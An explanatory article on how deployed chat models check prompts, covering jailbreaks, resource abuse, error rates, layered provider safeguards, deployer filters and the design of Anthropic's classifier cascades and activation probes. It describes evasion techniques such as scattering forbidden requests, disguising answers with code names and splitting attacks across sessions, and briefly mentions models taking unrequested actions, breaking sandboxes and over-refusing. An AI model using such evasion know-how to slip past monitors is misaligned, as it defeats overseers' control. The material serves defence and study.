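# Input validation in deployed language models and its limits against jailbreaks and resource abuse

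## What happens to a prompt, and what can go wrong with it?

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly computing a likely next piece and adding it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer requests, and the text of a request is the prompt. Input validation is any check on a request before the model answers it. These checks range in complexity from a length limit to a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that scores prompts, answers or both for prohibited content and can block them. Companies use these checks mainly against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and obtain a prohibited answer. They are much less effective against resource abuse, which is using a model in a way that consumes more computation or money than its owner agreed to or its task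 needs.

### From the user to the model and back

A request usually involves three parties. The user writes it. The deployer is the business or person who builds a service on a model and usually pays for its use. The provider runs the model and sells access to it. Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a furniture shop's website whether a sofa will fit through a 75-centimetre door. The customer is the user, the shop is the deployer, and a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is the provider. When someone uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both the deployer and the provider.

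Other sources use different terms. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls the businesses that build on its platform "operators", while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, refers to downstream developers in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The EU AI Act divides the roles differently. Under its *Article 3*, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes, and a business that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, so the furniture shop could be both.

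The customer's question is only a small part of what reaches the model. The shop's software puts its own instructions first, to be concise and talk about furniture (the system prompt). It adds the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps a page from the catalogue, then sends everything to the provider. The provider runs its checks and splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. Models read and write in tokens, and providers bill by them. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token of English is about four characters and that 100 tokens make about 75 words. The split depends on spelling, capitals and spaces, and the same text can have different token counts in different models.

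The model then works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, called decode, it produces the rest one at a time, using each new token to generate the next until it produces a special end token, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes. Prefill also stores intermediate results for every token in the key–value cache, which the model must read at every decode step. The two phases therefore strain the hardware differently. According to *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026), calculation speed limits prefill and memory access speed limits decode, which is why some recent systems run the two phases on separate machines.

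The provider can count the tokens in a prompt before the model starts, but not the tokens in the answer, because the model keeps generating until it produces an end token. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of D tokens, the end token is at position P + D + 1. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) therefore treats this position as unknown in advance.

Many current models also reason before they answer, generating tokens the user never sees in which they break the problem down and try different approaches. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, and OpenAI bills them as output. A sample usage record in the same guide shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, leaving 162 tokens, or about 120 words, for the visible answer. A deployer can limit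 output, but the limit covers hidden and visible tokens together. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it stops, and the deployer pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no visible answer. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

The person who decides how much to ask of a model is often not the one who pays for it. The customer with the sofa typically pays nothing. The shop pays the provider by the token for its own instructions, the customer's question, the hidden reasoning and the answer. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists rates several times higher for output than for input. The provider pays for chips and electricity and tries to recover the cost from its customers. In a provider's own chat app, where people pay a flat fee or nothing, the provider bears the cost of each further token.

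### What an exact rule can check

Input validation is much older than chat models. On the web, it means checking that what a visitor enters is what the site expects. MDN's *Input validation*, a reference page for web developers, separates checks of format from checks of content. If a field asks for a number between 0 and 10, the entry should be a number and should lie in that range. One line of code can check both for every possible entry. Dates take a little more work. InvenioRDM's *Sanitize input data*, a guide for programmers of research archives, gives the example of 2021-12-25, which has the right format but is wrong if the field calls for a start date in the future. Even an acceptable date is no use for a delivery if the firm does not deliver at Christmas. All of these checks are exact once someone has written down the rule.

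Security specialists advise programmers to list what input is acceptable and reject everything else, because a list of forbidden inputs will probably miss at least one. *CWE-20*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a colour field that should accept "red" or "blue" but reject "boat", even though "boat" is a harmless string of letters. *CWE-20* also shows that acceptable input can still cause problems. O'Reilly is a valid surname, but if a program pastes it straight into a database query, the apostrophe can change the meaning of the query, and if the program deletes the apostrophe, it records the wrong name.

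A programmer can stop a name like O'Reilly from breaking a database query by sending the name separately from the query, so that the database never treats it as an instruction. Language models have no such remedy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no inherent line between instructions and data.

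A general chat assistant can't limit users to a list of acceptable prompts, because people use it to type anything they like. Blocking a list of forbidden phrases works little better, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C makes this point about prompt injection, where untrusted text, often from a document that the model reads, overrides the deployer's instructions. It also applies to jailbreaks.

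There is no exact rule for what counts as "harmful". Providers do set some firm prohibitions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and gives the example of a request for help making a bomb. But whether answering a chemistry question amounts to such help depends on what the answer would add, who is likely to be asking and how bad the worst case is. Anthropic wants Claude to withhold real help towards biological or chemical weapons even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, but it also wants Claude to avoid refusing reasonable requests because of possible but highly unlikely harms. These decisions require weighing the likelihood of harm against its severity, and the result differs by subject. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, explains in an introduction to such filters that a classifier can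 learn to approximate these judgments from many examples of harmful and harmless text. Because the classifier only approximates them, it will sometimes be wrong.

A provider checking whether a prompt is "too expensive" can't yet measure most of the cost, because the model hasn't generated its output. The provider can apply an exact limit on prompt length, and OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, a software-security foundation's entry on excessive use of models, recommends input validation to enforce a reasonable size limit. But OpenAI warns its customers that the number of input tokens does not predict how many output tokens the model will generate. What counts as too expensive also depends on the task. Twenty thousand tokens of reasoning may be good value for analyzing a merger contract and excessive for the question about the sofa, and a provider that sees only the text may not know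 which kind of job the deployer wanted to pay for.

### Forbidden answers and excessive bills

A visitor to the furniture shop's site could jailbreak the assistant by disguising a request for weapon-making instructions. If the assistant supplies them in 300 words, the answer is forbidden but costs the shop almost nothing to generate. Another visitor could commit resource abuse by connecting a script that has the assistant, a general-purpose model, translate old novels all night. The translations are harmless, so a safety classifier is right to let them pass, but the shop has to pay for them.

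NIST classifies jailbreaking and resource abuse by the attacker's aim. It puts jailbreaking under "misuse enablement", the circumvention of restrictions on a model's use, and increased computation under "availability breakdown", the disruption of other people's access. The novels fit the second category only loosely, since the shop's other customers may notice nothing. OWASP's term "denial of wallet" fits them better. It means resource abuse that harms the victim through the bill, though the service may stay online. Even without an attacker, a fault in the shop's own software that resends one question every second can run up the same bill as a hostile script.

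A request can be a jailbreak, resource abuse, both or neither, because whether an answer is permitted is independent of whether producing it uses too many resources.

| | Computation in proportion to the task | Excessive computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted answer** | Neither: the customer asks about the sofa and the door | Resource abuse: a script translates novels at the shop's expense |
| **Prohibited answer** | Jailbreak: the assistant gives weapon instructions in one short reply | Both: the assistant writes a weapons manual as long as a book, and the shop pays for it |

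### How often a check is wrong

A check that works by estimation can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a prohibited one through (a false negative). In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 100 are attempted jailbreaks and 900 are harmless.

| | Check blocks | Check lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests** | 27 (false positives) | 873 | 900 |
| **Attempted jailbreaks** | 60 | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
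| **All requests** | 87 | 913 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is 27 out of 900, or 3%, and the false-negative rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. In the notation of *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), y is 1 for a malicious request and 0 for a benign one, and f is 0 when the check lets the request pass. The false-negative rate is Pr(f = 0 | y = 1), and the false-positive rate is 1 − Pr(f = 0 | y = 0).

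Neither rate measures the share of blocked requests that were harmless. Here that share is 27 out of 87, nearly a third, and it depends heavily on the mix of requests. If only one request in 1,000 were prohibited, the same check would block about 30 harmless requests and have a 60% chance of catching the prohibited one.

The invented rates are close to real ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared three existing guardrails on 105,000 samples. The guardrails flagged between 0.4% and 4.4% of the benign prompts and caught between 28.9% and 60.0% of the jailbreaks. LlamaGuard caught the fewest jailbreaks but caught 97.4% of the prompts in a separate category of harmful requests, so it seems to have missed jailbreaks more because of their disguise than their subject matter. False positive rates can also be far higher than 4%. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical safety, a classifier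 built on Claude Sonnet missed under 1% of harmful prompts but flagged 16 of 100 harmless ones, and a classifier built on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 45. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, so ordinary patients' questions would probably be flagged less often.

A jailbreak prompt that gets past the check can still fail, because the model may refuse it. Suppose the model refuses 25 of the 40 that got through and answers the other 15. The attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks that obtain the prohibited answer in a given test, is then 15%, compared with a false-negative rate of 40%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of monitors for Google's models, likewise counts an attack as successful only if the monitor fails to flag it and an automated rater judges the response harmful. *Breaking the Assumptions*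 (2026) reports the fraction of all conversations that were jailbroken.

Published success rates are hard to compare, partly because they depend on the number of attempts allowed. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) puts this at about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400, so the same system could have a reported rate of 1% in one paper and 98% in another.

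The other reason is the judge, usually another model, that decides whether an answer counts as prohibited. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that researchers seldom define success clearly, and that a judge may err more often on some kinds of jailbreak than on others. Repeated attempts also compound these errors. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in a hundred as a success, it has a 60% chance of reporting at least one success over 90 attempts, even when every answer is harmless.

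## Which checks do deployed chat models run on a prompt?

A check that misses 40% of jailbreaks is weak on its own, so providers run several, each using different information. The table lists them roughly in the order they apply to a request. Only some are input validation in the strict sense, which examines the request itself before the model starts to answer. The rest support it by examining the sender, the answer or the account's history, or by changing how the model behaves.

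| Layer | What it examines | What it can decide | What it cannot establish | Input validation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Account and key check** | The login or key sent with the request | Whether the account may use the model, and under which rules | Who is typing, and why | Supports it |
| **Format and length limits** | File type, structure, number of tokens | Whether the request is well formed and short enough | What the text means, or how long the answer will be | Yes |
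| **Request quotas** | The number of recent requests from an account | Whether to accept another one now | Whether any of them is harmful | Supports it |
| **Fixed rules and word lists** | Exact words and patterns | Whether a listed one occurs | What the user means by it | Yes |
| **Safety classifier on the prompt** | The wording of the prompt, often with earlier turns | Whether to block the request or send it elsewhere | What the model would have answered | Yes |
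| **Instructions that mark text as data** | Nothing, since they are only text added to the prompt | Nothing directly | Whether the model will follow them | Supports it |
| **Trained refusals** | Everything in the prompt | Whether to answer, and how fully | Whether the user's stated purpose is true | Supports it |
| **Checks on the answer** | The answer, and sometimes the model's internal state | Whether to stop or withhold it | What the user will do with it | Supports it |
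| **Later review** | Many conversations from one account | Whether to restrict or ban the account | What the same person does on accounts nobody has linked | Supports it |

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also sorts defences by stage: filters before the model, safety instructions in the system prompt, further training of the model, intervention while it generates, and filters on the finished answer. The scheme follows a single prompt through the model, so it leaves out accounts, quotas and later review, which current deployments depend on heavily.

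### The account behind the request

A person using a chat app logs in, while a program that calls a model through the provider's developer interface (the API) sends a secret key with each request. From the login or key, the provider can identify which account to bill and which rules to apply, but not who is typing. Every visitor to the furniture shop's site, for example, reaches the provider under the shop's key. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes a partial remedy in which a business can attach a "safety identifier" for each end user to its traffic. OpenAI can then act against one abusive visitor without cutting off the whole shop.

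The user's account matters most when the same request could be either useful or dangerous. A company's security team may ask a model to prove that a flaw in its software is exploitable, and an attacker may ask the same thing in the same words. No classifier can distinguish the two from the text alone, so OpenAI and Anthropic vet some customers in advance and give them a less restricted service.

Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, vetting widens what a model will do without removing the limits. OpenAI tested the model Astra with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue, one of the programme's access levels. On tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a flaw by using it, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorized mock attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still completed only 3.5% of a separate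 set of cybersecurity requests that went beyond the programme's purpose.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different access rules. Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

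Vetting makes trusted accounts a target, because a stolen login to one is more useful to an attacker than a login to an ordinary account. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities and trusted users who go beyond their approved work among the threats it plans for. It requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and it monitors them afterwards.

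### Length limits, quotas and word lists

Length limits are exact, but for current models they are very high. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, accepted up to 1 million tokens (about 750,000 words) and could return up to 128,000, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch. At the launch price of $50 per million output tokens, an answer of the maximum length cost $6.40. A limit this high protects the provider's machines from requests they can't handle, but the furniture shop would have to set a much lower one itself to protect its budget.

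A request quota caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. It slows down an attacker who needs many attempts, but does not stop any particular jailbreak. In one of Anthropic's internal tests of Fable 5, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind or restart whenever a safeguard blocked it. Under a hypothetical quota of ten requests a minute, 400 turns would take 40 minutes. This delay would be only a minor obstacle to the attacker, but it would give the provider time to notice a long run of blocked requests. An attacker with ten accounts could finish in four minutes.

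Word lists and other fixed rules take the least computation of any way to examine the text. They work well when the exact characters matter. For instance, the shop could use a pattern to find card numbers that customers type into the chat and remove them before sending the message on. Fixed rules work badly when meaning matters, because they miss reworded requests and block harmless ones. A list that blocked the word "kill" would also block a customer's question about how to kill moths in a wool sofa.

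### Classifiers on the prompt

Anthropic's Fable models use safety classifiers as input validation. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of the model, explains that the classifiers screened each prompt first and that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5.

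In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests to Fable were answered by Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, in a process called fallback. Anthropic said that it would tell users whenever this happened, and that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had set the classifiers to be cautious so that it could release Fable sooner. In biology and chemistry, it rerouted most requests, including harmless ones.

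Falling back to a weaker model means a false positive does less harm. A biology student whose question trips the classifier still gets an answer, and for an ordinary question that answer may be just as good. But an attacker caught by the classifier also gets another model to attack. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on the next version, Fable 5.1, paddo (2026) points out that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. The classifiers had kept those attackers away from the stronger model, so the remaining danger depended on how much harm the weaker one could do.

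Anthropic has adjusted these classifiers several times. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned after a June suspension with a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak behind the suspension in more than 99% of cases. Most of the later changes loosened the checks. In August, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in virology and toxicology. In September, it released Fable 5.1 with safeguards designed to block the same risky exchanges as before, but it now let users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

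Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released on November 9, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's. The drop in blocks isn't enough to confirm this, because a classifier blocks fewer requests if it gets better at recognizing harmless ones or if it becomes more lenient. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the false-negative rate on the same set of attacks before and after the change.

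The basic design is the same in 5.2, but the fallback now depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, most Claude apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. API customers have to set up fallback themselves. Anthropic has also expanded the two verification programmes through which organizations apply for Mythos, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Security teams can also use the cybersecurity programme to apply for advanced capabilities on some of the company's cheaper models.

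### Marking text as data

Once a prompt has passed the filters, the model receives it together with the deployer's instructions and any documents. A shop's software, for example, might put a catalogue page between markers and tell the model to treat the text between them as information and ignore any commands in it. Microsoft offers a version of this technique called "spotlighting", which changes the form of untrusted text so the model can more easily distinguish it from the rest.

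A language model can ignore these markers because it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Providers therefore train their models to prioritize the provider's and deployer's instructions over the user's, and to give text from outside documents no authority. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. It resisted 99.79% of commands hidden in outside content, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore fell from about 38 in every 1,000 to about 2. OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

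Marking helps mainly against prompt injection. It does much less against a jailbreak because the user is the one asking for the forbidden answer, and correctly identifying the request as the user's doesn't determine whether the model should grant it.

### What the model itself refuses

Providers train chat models to refuse certain requests or answer them only in part, and the models apply this training to everything in the prompt. Refusals by OpenAI's Astra matter more than most because it is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

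On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was larger in other areas, such as jailbreaks seeking high-risk biological help, where Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%.

OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers normally used with them, so 8.5% is not the share of cyber jailbreaks that would succeed against the deployed product. The comparison also makes Astra look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to defeat GPT models. OpenAI attributes the older models' low scores to this. It took half the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognize familiar attacks.

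A model can also score well by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Sol, a larger model in the same family, refused 79.8%. OpenAI suspects that Luna is more likely to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more conservative cybersecurity boundary, which it applies to accounts it considers higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use requests that the standard policy allows, so Astra can refuse a prompt from one account that it would answer from another.

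### Checks while the model answers

The main reason to check answers as well as prompts is that a user can disguise a harmful request, but a useful answer must still contain the forbidden information. OpenAI does much of its blocking when it checks answers, whereas Anthropic's fallback starts with the prompt.

Astra has two such systems. The first uses activation classifiers, which monitor activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. When their pattern suggests that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content. The system then ends the answer if the content is harmful and resumes it otherwise. OpenAI applies this system only to higher-risk uses, and it has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ.

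The second system covers all conversations and has two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI has trained to reason about safety classifies the answer by category of risk and blocks it if the risk is high. Most traffic never reaches the second tier, which reduces the computation needed. A question about sofas and the script that translates novels would both stop at the first tier.

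The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals, so these rates describe the combined effect of the model and its filters.

OpenAI also runs a monitor to catch the model doing something the user never asked for, such as deleting files or sending private data elsewhere. The monitor reads the model's hidden reasoning as well as its actions and can pause or end a task. It does not run in one of OpenAI's older interfaces for developers, and in some uses of the newer one it can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks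 with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Review after the answer

All the checks so far mostly judge one request or one conversation at a time. Someone planning a cyberattack can divide it into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for, and says it therefore assesses risk across whole operations and campaigns.

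When an account's risky activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can send the account for closer automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. It offers the invitation because a professional defender could make the same pattern of exploit requests as an attacker. OpenAI concedes that this overlap makes account-level enforcement imprecise.

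*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic method in which Claude reviews its own conversations. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case. The assessment takes little extra compute because the key–value cache already holds the conversation, so the model only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens.

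On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those with high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another AI system, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed. A model that a jailbreak has just misled may also be a poor judge of the same conversation, but Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The priority score is important because a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, far more than a small team could read.

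Reviewing conversations later requires storing them, which some business customers do not want their provider to do. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most powerful models. This is still the default for Fable 5.2, but Anthropic is preparing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run the automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own systems. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention.

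### Filters that deployers can install

The furniture shop does not have to rely entirely on its provider. It can filter or change what goes into the model and what comes out, and several large companies offer tools for this. Xu and colleagues call such a shop a black-box defender because it can't retrain the model it rents or read the model's activations.

Meta's Llama Guard is a safety classifier that anyone can download and run. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, accepts text and images and can classify either a user's prompt or a model's answer. It labels the content safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the categories of harm, such as violent crime or weapons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is also free to download but has no fixed list of categories. The deployer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a text violates it.

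Microsoft and Google sell their filters as cloud services. Microsoft's Prompt Shields looks for attacks rather than harmful subjects. It checks the user's prompt for attempts to get around the model's rules and separately checks documents for hidden instructions, which helps a shop whose assistant reads product pages written by suppliers. Google's Model Armor filters both prompts and answers for jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content, private data and malicious links. The deployer sets the confidence level at which a filter acts and chooses whether it blocks the text or only records it.

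These tools are input validation in the strict sense when they check the prompt before the model runs. When they check the answer, they support input validation. Xu and colleagues warn that defences which call an additional model can multiply the cost of a query and slow down the reply. If the shop uses a separate classifier to check both the question and the answer, each question about a sofa requires three model runs instead of one.

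A deployer has one advantage over the provider because it knows what its service is for. OpenAI can't reject a request to translate a novel, because many of its customers want that, but the furniture shop can reject anything unrelated to furniture, delivery or returns. This is close to the old security advice to list what is acceptable and refuse everything else. However, a classifier still has to judge which questions are about furniture, and it will sometimes turn away a real customer.

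## How does a production safety classifier work?

The best-documented safety classifiers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of what they should allow and block, which is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic described a first version in January 2025 and, in January 2026, a newer one that needs much less compute. The company put the newer version into service early in 2026, according to Understanding AI's June 2026 article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

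### The 2025 version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version from rules in ordinary language. In the rules for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications counted as harmless, while acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals counted as harmful. The harmless list is essential for limiting wrongful refusals because it gives the classifier examples of what is permitted.

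Anthropic then turned the rules into training examples, using a language model that it had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translated the examples, reworded them and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent new attacks. It also added a large pool of ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate a new training set without collecting examples by hand.

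The system had two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had retrained for the job. The input classifier read the prompt. The output classifier read only the answer, and it had to work while the model was still writing, because chat services show users an answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. In a sample of attacks from Anthropic's tests, about 14% got past the model's own refusals. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%.

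The prototype was too strict to use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. In automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, the improved system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is a rough estimate, because it represents only about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000.

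### Reading the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between input and output classifiers. Some scattered a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input classifier did not detect it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which did not receive the prompt, did not flag it. These disguises also reduced the model's performance. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another.

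Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, a safety classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt that led to it. It first judges the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it judges the answer in batches of tokens, each time in the context of the whole conversation. If a prompt sets up a code name for a chemical and the answer uses it, the exchange classifier has the prompt's definition of the code name when it judges the answer.

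The existing input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier, so it needed no special training. But using it this way took about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, because every answer was now processed by a larger model than the old output classifier.

### Screening cheaply first

To reduce compute, Anthropic built a cascade, a two-stage system like OpenAI's for Astra. Its first stage uses little compute and looks for jailbreak attempts instead of sensitive topics. This stage sends flagged exchanges to the second stage instead of refusing them, so it can flag many more without annoying users. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

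In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, used about a third of the compute, and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that.

The complete system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. The updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut computation by a factor of 3, so the other changes account for a factor of about 1.8.

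The second stage can only catch attacks that the first stage passes on, so Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test sets. The lightweight first-stage classifier still had to read every exchange and used more than three-quarters of the compute, which made it the obvious place to look for further savings.

### Scoring the model's own activations

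In the final 2026 system, the first stage is a linear probe, a formula that scores the guarded model's activations. The probe reuses the processing the guarded model has already done to answer, whereas a separate classifier has to process the conversation from the beginning. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

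A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the two using Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose design is public. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

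z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training sets W and b. The sum z(t), called the logit, can be any number. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% that the exchange is harmful, a logit of 3 to about 95%, and a logit of −4 to about 2%.

A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless text. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

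s(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose one token has a logit of 8, which alone would mean a probability above 99.9%, and the 15 tokens before it each have a logit of −4. The average is (8 − 60) / 16 = −3.25, which corresponds to a probability below 4%. A run of suspicious tokens would still raise the average. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in tests.

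### Why harmless openings need special treatment

The probe has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations might open with the same ordinary chemistry questions, after which one stays harmless and the other goes on to something forbidden. Every token in the second conversation is labeled "harmful", including those in the harmless opening. If training gives all tokens equal weight, the probe does best by giving a score of 50% throughout the opening. It would then rate many innocent conversations as 50% likely to be harmful.

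Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the tokens unequally in the loss, the total penalty that training tries to reduce:

L = Σ w(t) × penalty(t)

w(t) = e^(s(t)/τ) / Σ e^(s(u)/τ), where the sum runs over all positions u in the exchange

The penalty at each token is −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The softmax function sets the weights, which add up to 1 and grow exponentially with the smoothed logit, so tokens at which the probe detects nothing wrong get very little weight. The temperature τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores.

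For example, an exchange with four positions might have smoothed logits of −4, −4, −4 and 3. Softmax weighting would then give the last position 99.7% of the weight and each of the others about 0.1%.

| Correct label for the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| **Harmless** | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right to give low scores to the innocent opening and a high one at the end. Equal weights would still penalize it heavily for the opening, while softmax weights barely penalize it. If the exchange is harmless, the high final score is a false alarm, and softmax weights make the penalty about four times as large as equal weights would. This suits a system that checks answers as they appear, because a single confident mistake is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

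Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work it had not used in training. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

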